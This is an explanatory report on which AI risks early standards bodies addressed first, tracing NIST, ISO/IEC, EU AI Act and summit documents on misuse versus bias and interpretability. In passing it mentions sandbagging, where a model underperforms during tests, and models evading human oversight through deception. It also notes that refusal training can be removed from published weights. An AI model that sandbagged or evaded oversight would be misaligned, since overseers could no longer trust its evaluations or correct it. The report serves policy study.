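# Which risks to address first when setting early standards for advanced AI

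## What does it mean for a standards process to put one AI risk before another?

AI standards are agreed documents that set out how developers should build, test, manage or report on AI systems. The bodies that write them cannot address every concern at once. Some people in the field want the first standards for advanced AI to deal with catastrophic misuse, the deliberate use of an AI system to cause mass harm, for instance with a biological weapon. Others would begin with broader concerns that affect many ordinary uses, such as bias (unfair or harmful differences in how a system treats groups of people), privacy, transparency, and interpretability (how well people can understand how a model reaches its outputs).

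The order in which standards bodies address risks results from many smaller decisions about who may work on what, by when, and with what legal effect. These bodies rarely publish a ranked list.

### Who writes standards

The international standards organisations define a standard as a document, agreed by expert consensus and approved by a recognised body, that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use (reproduced in Electropedia, *standard*, 2013). A note to the definition adds that standards should rest on "the consolidated results of science, technology and experience". That condition is hard to meet for advanced AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose systems, and notes that most AI risk-management standards predate these systems.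 A committee must therefore either wait for consolidated results and be late on the newest dangers, or write standards on thinner evidence than the definition assumes.

In practice people also use the word "standard" for less formal texts. *Concepts, terms, definitions*, a glossary from the Croatian standards institute HZN, uses the wider term "normative document", which includes codes of practice, technical specifications and regulations as well as standards. Much of the argument about AI concerns this wider category.

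Of the groups that write standards, the formal bodies are the slowest and the most widely recognised. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work on AI through a joint committee, SC 42, which ISO dates to 2017. According to its *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024), the committee approves new projects around its plenary meetings. Its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1, traces several projects to ideas from public workshops. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC have had a joint AI committee, JTC 21, since June 2021. Experts join it through their national standards bodies.

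Government institutes can publish guidance on their own authority. The main American one is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which wrote the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. NIST has a testing centre that was called CAISI until autumn 2026 and is now called CAISSI. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI).

A law can also create a drafting group. The European Union's AI Act provided for a code of practice on general-purpose models, and the European Commission chose independent experts to write it (EPRS, 2025). Companies also write guidance through associations such as the Frontier Model Forum, whose members develop the most capable models. Ziosi and colleagues class the Forum's documents with AISI's as specific technical guidance that its publishers can easily update. Being easy to update is an advantage over a formal standard, but a company group also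 chooses its own subjects.

### How much force a standard has

A developer can ignore voluntary guidance, such as NIST's framework, without breaking the law, unless a contract or statute refers to it.

A statutory duty applies even if no standard exists. Article 55 of the AI Act (reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*) requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which are large-scale risks specific to such models. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The article mostly doesn't specify how providers should do these things.

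Harmonised standards connect the two. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the process starts when the Commission sends the European standards organisations a request that names the legal requirements to cover. JTC 21 drafts the text while Commission officials observe and comment. After publication, the Commission checks the standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Union's Official Journal. A system that complies with the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means regulators must presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements unless they can prove otherwise. Providers may comply with the Act in another way, but they don't get this presumption if they do.

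Small differences in legal status matter because a risk can move up the order when a legislator attaches legal effect to guidance, even if the guidance itself doesn't change. The code of practice is voluntary and carries no presumption of conformity, although providers may rely on it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55 until a harmonised standard appears. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes a planned overview of the whole suite of AI Act standards, which will be purely informative and will also confer no presumption. An existing international standard may not help a provider comply with the law at all. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, helps organisations set up a management system for AI, but the European Commission judged its goals and definitions out of line with the Act and asked for a new document.

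### Five places where an order gets set

The most direct way to put one risk before another is to decide what a standards body may work on. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes a remit that includes unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Bias isn't on the centre's list of tasks, so CAISSI isn't set to address it even after those risks, though other parts of NIST still can.

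A standards process can also put one risk before another through **which document comes first**. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and quality management. The quality management standard was published first. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. A company that follows it should have better records of how it built a hiring tool, but other documents in the suite cover how to examine the tool's training data for bias. The quality management standard was probably easier to finish, because procedural standards have long precedents in other industries, while standards for accuracy or robustness need test methods that experts may still dispute. Its early publication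 should therefore not be read as a judgement that quality management matters most.

A single document can set an order by separating **mandatory and optional content**. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts NIST's framework for developers of large models. It marks some steps as minimum expectations for anyone who uses the profile and treats the remaining guidance as a way to go further. The minimum includes setting thresholds for unacceptable risk, listing foreseeable misuses, and using red teams, groups that attack a system to find its faults. It also includes a check for severe or catastrophic impacts, whose factors include both weapons misuse and "correlated bias and discrimination", so bias and biological weapons enter the minimum through the same step. Interpretability methods suited to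 large models are left to a roadmap for future versions. The profile is voluntary, so a developer who skips the minimum faces no penalty. The European code of practice sorts risks in a comparable way but is backed by a statute.

Legislators put some risks before others by setting earlier deadlines for them. Under the AI Act's original timetable, bans on certain practices applied from 2 February 2025 and most of the Act from 2 August 2026 (KAN, *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal*). Duties on general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, a year before most of the Act (European Commission, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*).

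A compliance deadline does not ensure that the standards meant to help companies comply will be ready in time. The code of practice was due by 2 May 2025, but Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) reports that the final text came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began. The harmonised standards ran so late that CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed them up, as CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that October. A recital to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, acknowledges that late standards helped make compliance more burdensome than legislators had expected.

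A standards body can put one risk before another through how it assigns **staff and money**, without announcing any priorities. In 2026 NIST reorganised its AI consortium, a group of more than 280 companies, universities and other organisations, into six task groups. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* lists one on chemical and biological security and another with "bias effects" in its title. The second title could mislead, because little of that group's work concerns unfair treatment of groups of people. It will work with an intelligence research agency on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, flawed reasoning and system vulnerabilities, so that analysts can use language models. Outsiders will struggle to judge how much effort each subject receives, because NIST had published no records of the consortium's earlier meetings or results, according to FedScoop's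 *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

Funding for European experts is easier to trace. The European Commission gives grants to CEN and CENELEC for the AI Act standards, and one EU-funded fellowship programme has paid over €7 million to more than 900 experts across information technology, or about €8,000 each. Most of their time must be funded by someone else, presumably their employers, who have their own views on which standards their staff should work on.

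These decisions can put different risks first. The AI Act set an earlier deadline for general-purpose models than for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure, but the harmonised standards now in preparation are for the high-risk systems.

### Harms and means of checking for them

The items on the list are different kinds of things, although ranking them suggests they are alike. Biological misuse is harm that someone causes on purpose with the help of an AI system. Bias is harm that arises in ordinary use, often without anyone intending it. For example, a hiring tool can reject qualified women while being used for its intended purpose. Interpretability is a way of finding out whether a model has a fault, and by itself it neither causes harm nor protects anyone from it.

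Established safety practice gives a test for the difference. As Ziosi and colleagues explain, ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide on safety in standards, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. One can at least ask how probable and how severe a biological attack or a pattern of discrimination would be, but the question makes no sense for interpretability. The closest match in Barrett and colleagues' list of severe harm factors is "loss of understanding and control" of a system in the real world, and even there the danger is what the system might do once people no longer understand it.

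A conventional standards process also tends to identify bias before misuse such as building biological weapons, because a risk assessment normally starts from a product's intended use. That scope covers discrimination by a hiring tool, but a terrorist's use of a general chatbot falls outside it unless the drafters extend it to foreseeable misuse. Ziosi and colleagues hold that decision-makers must extend it for frontier AI, but they describe the methods for anticipating misuse as immature and report that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. People who want standards to address misuse first therefore have to extend the scope of the assessment as well as change the ranking of risks.

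Work on interpretability does not necessarily have to come before work on misuse or bias. An evaluator can ask a model laboratory questions and mark its answers, and an auditor can compare rejection rates between two groups of applicants. Neither needs to know what happens inside the model. Inspecting the inside becomes more valuable when behaviour may mislead, as with sandbagging, where a model performs below its real ability during a test. Barrett and colleagues add sandbagging to their list of risks in connection with tests for hazardous capabilities. Work on interpretability could help whichever harm comes first, but a standard for it would still have to specify what the inspector is looking for. A standards body could sensibly choose misuse as its first harm and interpretability as one of its first methods, so "bias, transparency and interpretability" makes a poor single alternative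 to catastrophic misuse.

### Coverage and timing

Two measures help to compare one order with another. The first is coverage, the range of harms, systems and affected people for which a standard gives usable requirements. A clause that requires developers to consider bias but gives no method or threshold adds very little coverage. Coverage can also be broad in one respect and narrow in another. For example, the European suite for high-risk systems spans many requirements but leaves the separate duties on general-purpose models to the code.

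Timing means when a usable standard exists relative to when the harm arrives and how fast the technology changes. The publication date may not be the one that matters. The European Commission first asked for AI standards in 2023. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* says it applies as a harmonised standard from 14 October 2026. The first document in the series therefore took about three years.

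A hypothetical example shows how the two measures conflict. Suppose a committee has enough staff to write only one of two standards, a narrow one on biological misuse that would take one year or a broad one on biological misuse, bias and privacy that would take three. Once usable, a standard scores one point a year for each harm it covers. After three years, the narrow standard would have two points and the broad one none. After four years, they would be tied at three, and from then on the broad standard would gain two more points a year than the narrow one.

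The result depends on treating the three harms as equally important. If misuse counts *w* times as much as bias or privacy, then after *T* years the narrow standard scores *w*(*T* − 1) points and the broad one scores (*w* + 2)(*T* − 3). The totals are equal when *T* = *w* + 3. A committee that gives misuse ten times the weight would wait thirteen years for the broad standard to catch up, and few documents about AI are likely to stay useful that long. If both standards go out of date at the end of year five, the broad one scores higher only when *w* is below 2.

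The timing of each harm can reverse this. Suppose biased hiring tools are already in use, but no model will give serious help with a biological weapon until year four. The narrow standard's two-year lead then adds no protection, because the broad standard will be ready before the dangerous model appears. If that model appears in year two, the lead provides protection when it is needed, and counting years understates its value because one successful attack could do more damage than many years of the other harms. The committee has to choose before it knows which case it faces.

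## What did the first AI standards cover, and how did misuse move to the front?

The first official guidance on AI risk, from 2021 and 2022, dealt mainly with explainability and bias and gave little space to catastrophic misuse. By July 2024 the American government had a draft guideline devoted entirely to misuse. Much of this change happened at NIST, which publishes its drafts and the comments it receives. Readers can see who asked for what and which words changed, though NIST seldom explained why it changed them.

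### Explainability and bias, 2021 to 2022

In September 2021 NIST published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), which proposes that AI systems that explain their decisions should give evidence or reasons for their output, in a form their audience can understand. The explanation must also reflect how the system really reached the output. Even a correct output can come with a false explanation, as when a lending system rightly refuses a loan but gives a false reason. Finally, the system should recognise the limits of its design. For example, a bird classifier given a photograph of an apple should report that it can't find a bird.

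Two months later, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), a technical report, which informs readers but sets no requirements. It distinguishes bias that a system needs to do its job from unwanted bias, which it traces to human habits of thought, data and engineering decisions. It also describes several fairness metrics and ways to treat unwanted bias at each stage of a system's life.

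NIST's own guidance on bias followed in March 2022. In *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) argue that existing remedies concentrated on data and algorithms and overlooked systemic bias, which comes from how institutions work, and human bias, which comes from mental shortcuts. For example, if an employer has long favoured one group, its hiring records will reflect that preference, and a better algorithm won't remove it from the records. Despite its title, the publication is voluntary guidance, and Schwartz and colleagues describe it as a first step.

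None of these documents compares bias or explainability with biological weapons as a priority, but the laws they cite suggest one reason these subjects came first. American law already prohibited discrimination in employment, lending and housing, and courts had long experience with statistical evidence of it. Federal guidelines on hiring generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If a hiring tool accepts 50% of men, for example, it falls below that threshold when it accepts fewer than 40% of women. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that courts still disagreed about which statistical tests to require, but standards writers could at least start from a legally recognised harm and a rough threshold. Explainability also had some basis in law. Phillips and colleagues cite the American law on credit reporting and the European data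 protection regulation, which both require organisations to give people information about certain decisions, whereas no comparable statute covered how developers should keep a chatbot from helping with a weapon.

The kinds of AI then in use probably mattered as much. Phillips and colleagues take their examples from systems that evaluate loan applications, recommend jail sentences and contribute to medical diagnoses. Schwartz and colleagues cite harm in hiring, health care and criminal justice. A loan-scoring model can treat applicants unfairly, but nobody can use it to learn how to grow a virus. NIST introduced the work on explainability by pointing out that AI was making more consequential decisions about people's lives.

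NIST was also following instructions. An executive order required its August 2019 plan for work on AI standards, and its later research on trustworthy AI continued from that plan. Phillips and colleagues write that NIST's AI priorities are informed by statutory mandates, White House directions and the needs of industry, other agencies and researchers. The White House can therefore change the order of NIST's work, as it did in 2023.

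Public comments pushed the bias guidance further towards civil rights. *Comment of 20 Civil Rights and Community-Based Organizations* (2021) called NIST's focus on fixing the algorithm "unhelpful and dangerously idealistic". The ACLU, a civil-liberties group, said the draft neglected the legal context in which people use AI. Schwartz and colleagues say they added the final version's section on discrimination law in response to comments.

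### The seven characteristics of trustworthy AI

In a 2020 law, Congress directed NIST to write a general framework for AI risk. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) applies to any AI system in any sector and names seven characteristics of a trustworthy system.

| Characteristic | Meaning in plain terms |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | The system does what its intended use requires, and keeps doing it |
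| Safe | It does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions |
| Secure and resilient | It resists attack and unauthorised access, and recovers from unexpected events |
| Accountable and transparent | People can get information about the system, and someone answers for its results |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system works and what its outputs mean |
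| Privacy-enhanced | It protects personal information and people's control over it |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Its developers look for and reduce systemic, statistical and human bias |

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics, and accountability and transparency as relevant to all of them. It does not otherwise rank the characteristics, because their importance varies with the situation. The broader concerns account for four of the seven rows. Misuse has no row of its own and appears under security, which covers "unexpected or adversarial use (or abuse or misuse) of the model or data".

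Under the framework, each organisation sets its own priorities and should give the most urgent attention to the risks it judges highest for a system in its context of use. NIST does not prescribe how much risk is tolerable, but it says that safety risks involving serious injury or death call for the most urgent treatment. It also says that development and deployment should stop where "catastrophic risks are present", severe harm is already occurring or significant harm is imminent, until the organisation can manage the risks.

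The framework gives a clear instruction to organisations that find a catastrophic risk, but its advice on where to look first mostly directs them to ordinary harms. NIST suggests giving higher initial priority to systems that learn from sensitive personal data or whose outputs affect people, and lower initial priority to systems that interact only with other computers and learn from non-sensitive data, such as measurements of the physical environment. A company using that test might give an automated protein-design system low priority, although NIST cautions that systems without human users can still affect safety downstream.

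### Catastrophic risk in the framework's drafts

Several groups had pressed NIST to pay more attention to unlikely but very severe events. When the agency first asked for ideas in 2021, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, proposed that it address risks that are "long-term, low probability, systemic, and high impact". Researchers at UC Berkeley wanted NIST to cover global catastrophic risks, including those from misuse, and warned that assessing only intended uses would not be enough. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute also asked NIST to be sensitive to risks of low probability and high severity.

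NIST's concept paper of December 2021 used the Future of Life Institute's phrase word for word. It also recommended managing the combined risk from many improbable, high-consequence effects, and ensuring the alignment of increasingly powerful systems, meaning that they do what people intend. Judging by the matching words, NIST probably took the passage from the institute's reply.

The passage was missing from the first full draft in March 2022. The Future of Life Institute (2022) still commended that draft for mentioning low-probability events, but other readers objected to the omission. Schuett and Anderljung (2022), writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit in Oxford, asked NIST to restore the passage. In *Comments on the Initial Draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, they argued that catastrophic events warrant attention because of their potential impact, even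 if they are unlikely. They also pointed out that NIST's older guidance on risk assessment already included "catastrophic adverse effects" in its scale of impacts. They asked NIST to add a new characteristic called "Misuse/Abuse" as well, and gave the examples of people using language models to write fake news or drug-discovery systems to identify new toxins.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *NIST’s Artificial Intelligence Framework Should Address Low-Probability, High-Impact Risks* (2022) made a second argument, that COVID-19 had shown the danger of failing to prepare for improbable disasters. It also explained that the framework's wording could matter even though the document was voluntary, because courts and insurers might expect developers to follow it as part of due care. If they did, developers could more easily ignore a risk that NIST left out.

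NIST met these requests only in small ways. Its second draft described AI risks neutrally as "high- or low-probability", a phrase that the Federation of American Scientists, a science-policy group, welcomed and that NIST kept in the final text. NIST did not restore the concept paper's passage or add the misuse characteristic, but one small change suggests that someone there had considered misuse. Schuett and Anderljung quote the first draft as covering "unexpected or adversarial use of the model or data", and the final framework adds "or abuse or misuse" in brackets to the same phrase. By contrast, the civil-rights groups, who could cite statutes, had obtained a whole section in the guidance on bias.

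Barrett and colleagues, who later produced the profile for general-purpose models, wrote the missing guidance themselves. They published *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022) to show how AI standards could deal with catastrophic risks, and revised it in February 2023 to match NIST's final framework. NIST had not adopted it, so it carried less weight than a phrase in the framework would have.

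### General-purpose models and Executive Order 14110

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, eight weeks before NIST published the framework. The advice to set priorities by context of use suits a hiring tool, but a chatbot has no single context, and its developer cannot know what most people will do with it. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published an account of its safety testing, which covered whether the model could help someone build a weapon. OpenAI concluded that the model alone was not enough to do so, but that it could shorten research time.

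AI companies soon made their own proposals for what the government should examine. Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment*, from June 2023, asked the Commerce Department to support tests for dangerous capabilities and a confidential register of large training runs. It also asked the government to require outside red-teaming before companies released advanced models. Anthropic favoured more money for research on interpretability, one of the broader concerns, but called a legal requirement premature. Its reasons were practical and unrelated to the importance of interpretability, since developers could not yet comply and nobody knew how to measure it.

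The White House changed the order of work on 30 October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to impose reporting duties on companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition gave three examples of such a risk:

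- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks;
- evading human control through deception.

Companies had to tell the federal government about their training plans, the results of their red-team tests and how they protected their models' weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). Until the Commerce Department set other technical conditions, this duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA, so the order's focus on biological weapons affected which developers had to report.

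The order also covered most of the broader concerns, with long sections on civil rights, consumers, workers and privacy. Those sections mostly directed federal agencies to coordinate, enforce existing law or write guidance, while the reporting duties bound private developers directly, so misuse came first in legal force.

The documents show only that the White House told NIST to write guidance on generative AI and on dual-use models, and that NIST had said two years earlier that it took direction from the White House. Commentators often attribute the shift to the arrival of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the timing fits, but the order names neither product and lobbying would fit the same dates. Anthropic had asked for a register of training runs four months before the order required reports on them, but that sequence doesn't prove influence either.

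### The Bletchley and Seoul summits

Two days after Biden signed the order, Britain opened an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The British government's scoping paper of September 2023 limited the meeting to the most capable models and to two kinds of risk, misuse and loss of control. It described bias and misinformation as important but left them to existing international and national processes. Trade unions and campaign groups protested that this excluded the people AI was already affecting.

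Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which lists fairness, transparency, privacy and bias reduction among the issues governments need to address. The signatories also expressed particular concern about the most capable models, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration set no requirements for developers. The more lasting result was the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States both announced that week. The American institute was part of NIST, and its staff later wrote the misuse guideline.

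At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies agreed to define thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company would choose its own thresholds, with input from others where appropriate. The companies also promised to publish their safety frameworks before the following summit, in February 2025. In a separate statement, ministers gave examples of severe risks, including models that could meaningfully help non-state groups obtain or use chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight.

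The companies treated transparency as a way to show how they were managing severe risks. In its framework, NIST had described it as a characteristic that every trustworthy system should have, whether or not the system posed a catastrophic risk.

### NIST AI 600-1 and AI 800-1

On 26 July 2024, the executive order's 270-day deadline, NIST published two documents that put risks in different orders. NIST AI 600-1 applies the general framework to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. It names twelve risks and suggests about two hundred actions for managing them. It lists CBRN weapons first and harmful bias sixth, which could look like a ranking.

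NIST lists the risks alphabetically, from "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) and "confabulation" (confident false statements) to "value chain" (components from other companies). In the April 2024 draft, bias came eleventh because its heading began with "Toxicity". It rose five places when NIST changed the heading to "Harmful Bias and Homogenization". The position of weapons in the list is therefore not evidence that NIST thought them the most urgent risk.

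Listing weapons as a risk also left unclear what developers should look for. In June 2024 comments, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security argued that the draft's category, "CBRN Information", was too broad because it could include general facts about the anthrax bacterium, which also occurs in nature. The center also considered it too narrow, because a laboratory robot that could build a pathogen unaided would provide a dangerous capability without giving anyone information. The draft mainly recommended removing hazardous material from training data, and the center also wanted measures during training and after release.

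The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security also proposed an order for addressing biological risks. It argued that because organisations have limited resources, they should begin with unacceptable dangers instead of assessing every possible dual use. It gave particular weight to tools that could help someone revive an extinct virus, or create a new pathogen, that could start a pandemic. The center conceded that one study of experts using GPT-4 had found gains too small to be statistically significant. It based its case partly on where model capabilities and laboratory automation were heading. In the final version, NIST renamed the category "CBRN Information or Capabilities". That matches part of the center's request, but NIST kept chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together.

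The other document, a draft called NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, set much clearer priorities. In it, the new American safety institute asked developers to anticipate how people might misuse a model, plan how to manage that risk, protect the model from theft and measure its potential for misuse. It also asked them to decide before release whether their safeguards were adequate, watch for misuse afterwards and be open about what they had done. The harms it covered included biological weapons and cyberattacks, but also sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults, so a guideline on misuse is broader than one on catastrophe.

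The decision to focus on misuse was partly the institute's own. The executive order had asked for guidelines on the "safety, security, and trustworthiness" of dual-use models, which could have included bias or interpretability. Limiting the guideline to deliberate misuse also left out most of the risk that a model might escape human control, which the order and both summits had included. The narrower scope let the institute take developers through the whole process, from planning to monitoring. NIST AI 600-1 covers many more harms, but a developer has to assemble a comparable process for any one of them from a long table of suggested actions.

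The institute published a second draft of AI 800-1 on 15 January 2025. The draft still covered only misuse, but it added appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse, and more detail on models whose weights anyone can download. It also emphasized marginal risk more, meaning the danger a model adds to what people could already do with other tools. Five days later, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had required NIST to write guidelines for advanced AI models.

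## What are the arguments for each order?

Writers on both sides usually accept that both sets of harms matter. They disagree about what a first standard could achieve and how soon it would be ready.

### The case for starting with catastrophic misuse

The case for addressing misuse first starts from the claim that some harms are too large for people to improve standards in the usual way, by learning from accidents. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Holden Karnofsky (2024) looks for AI capabilities that could justify costly precautions. His threshold is a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. For comparison, he elsewhere quotes an estimate that COVID-19 would reduce economic output by $13.8 trillion by 2024.

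Karnofsky doesn't think a large potential loss is enough to give a risk priority, because society can respond to some harms after they start. If criminals used AI for large-scale fraud, the first incidents might lead banks to spend more on detection, perhaps with the same kind of AI, and so limit the total damage. A weapon that started a pandemic would leave much less time to respond. Some decisions by developers are also hard to reverse. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with a copy can remove the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, and the company can't recall the copies.

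Dean Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that AI policy should focus first on the most capable, or "frontier", models, partly because few companies build them. A government can keep track of a few firms without hiring many more staff, whereas overseeing hiring software would mean keeping track of employers throughout the economy. Ball adds that new capabilities are most likely to appear first at frontier firms, and that other developers will probably treat those firms' practices as a benchmark.

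The small number of firms is an advantage that may not last. Ball expects any capability that is expensive today to cost about a tenth as much within a year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to build today would cost about $1 million in two years, and many more developers could afford one. The small number of firms is therefore a better argument for acting early than for keeping a standard narrow permanently.

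Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (March 2024) calls for outside testing of the most capable AI systems. It names election integrity, harmful discrimination and misuse that threatens national security as issues that need such oversight. It picks national security as an area where outside testing already seems useful, because some of the relevant knowledge is classified and only certain governments can test for these risks. For instance, a company's biologists may not know which technical obstacle defeated an earlier weapons programme, and a government that does know will not publish it. Anthropic thinks companies and universities can develop the vast majority of tests themselves.

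This argument is about readiness. Anthropic doesn't claim that discrimination matters less, and it expects society to demand outside tests in several areas eventually. Secrecy also makes a formal standard harder to write. Experts from many organisations have to read a standard before they can agree on it, so it can't contain a classified test. A standard could require developers to submit their models to a government laboratory, but the laboratory would have to keep the questions and pass marks secret.

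Finally, a short list should be easier to agree on and enforce. Anthropic wants the law to require only a small, carefully chosen set of tests, since rules burden regulators and companies and are hard to remove later. The goal is also less disputed, since almost nobody thinks a chatbot should help a terrorist make a weapon, whereas people who agree that a hiring tool should be fair still disagree about which statistical measure of fairness to use.

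Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument. It mainly sells access to models whose weights it keeps private, so it can monitor users and block dangerous requests. Ball notes that developers who publish their weights often can't monitor use or guarantee that safeguards will stay in place. A standard that began with misuse could therefore burden Anthropic's open-weight competitors the most. Anthropic says it is "not an impartial actor" on what developers should be allowed to release openly. The argument may still be right, but support from people outside the company counts for more. Ball provides some, although he wants private bodies to do the certifying because he thinks government agencies adopt technology slowly and Congress often underfunds them. Karnofsky is less independent, because he later led work on Anthropic's own safety policy.

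### If-then commitments

Karnofsky helped develop a method that turns these premises into rules. He explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer or regulator names a dangerous capability and the safeguards that must be in place if a model has it. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer delays the model.

In his main example, the capability is advising a malicious person on how to make and release a weapon of mass destruction. The person has a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. The model has the capability if its advice gives that person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. The developer must then make sure that even determined users reliably fail to get the advice, and that terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that can't do both shouldn't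 release the model or even store it.

People can accept such a rule without agreeing on when, or whether, the capability will arrive, which is part of its appeal. Those who expect it soon can expect strong safeguards soon, while those who think it will never arrive can expect the rule to require little more than regular testing. Karnofsky hoped that companies and government institutes would try out commitments first, and that formal standards, such as ISO's, would become more important within one or two years. Regulators could then require practices that had already worked.

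If-then rules suit some harms much better than others. In the Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky says they are a poor fit for risks that build up over many smaller incidents, which may be better handled by noticing problems and reacting to them. Most bias in hiring or lending builds up this way. One rejected applicant is not a catastrophe, and the employer may see the pattern only after comparing thousands of decisions. A standards body that adopts if-then rules because they are clear will therefore tend to leave bias out, even if it never decides that bias is less important.

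Voluntary commitments have also shown a weakness in practice. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was one of the first policies of this type, and the company published a heavily revised third version in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the company's two main reasons. One was that Anthropic would fall behind if it slowed down to add safeguards while less careful competitors did not. The other was that the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached a threshold, because reaching one would trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

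In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that he wanted the original policies to make companies work urgently on safeguards, and that this did not require ironclad commitments. Some readers who discussed the piece on LessWrong, an online forum, had understood the policy as a promise to pause and accused the company of breaking it.

Both of Anthropic's reasons support a common standard with outside testers. A rule that applied to every developer would put careful ones at less of a disadvantage, and a tester with no model to sell would have less reason to overlook that a model had crossed a threshold. But these reasons don't show that the standard should cover only misuse, since a company that tests its own hiring tool for bias has the same incentive to find none.

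### The case for starting with broader concerns

People who want to start with broader concerns point out that AI systems are already harming people. A standard could help identifiable people this year, such as a rejected job applicant or a defendant with an inaccurate risk score. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, both critics of the AI industry, made this case in *Scientific American* in 2023 under a title that urged readers to focus on real harm over "end-of-humanity hype". The same year, Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, warned that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones diverts resources and legislative attention. An editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, called for an end to talk of "tomorrow’s AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today.

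In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, objected to how people were defining the problem. They noted that major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products. They argued that a purely technical agenda could not deal with either present or future dangers, and called for a "sociotechnical" approach, which examines an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. For a hiring tool, that would include who can appeal against a decision as well as how accurate the tool is.

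The same approach can also change what a standard on misuse covers. In the Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky accepts that strict enough controls on materials and technologies such as DNA synthesis could make some weapons infeasible even for someone with expert advice. A standard that covered only the model would leave out the companies that sell synthetic DNA. Lazar and Nelson's argument is therefore partly about what any standard should contain, whichever harm comes first.

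Another premise is that broader concerns offer more evidence and law to build on. For example, American discrimination law already gave standards writers a recognised harm and the four-fifths threshold. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) reports that she and a colleague reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published by November 2023. Only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with human extinction, and about two-thirds proposed or tested practical ways to reduce a risk. She argues that legislators can write rules about failures they can observe without first deciding whether superintelligent AI is plausible.

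The review shows that standards writers have practical work to draw on, but it doesn't establish that bias should come first. Many of the papers concerned engineering problems and cybersecurity, which can matter for misuse too. The small number of papers on extinction is also weak evidence about biological misuse, since a terrorist attack could kill thousands of people without threatening humanity's survival.

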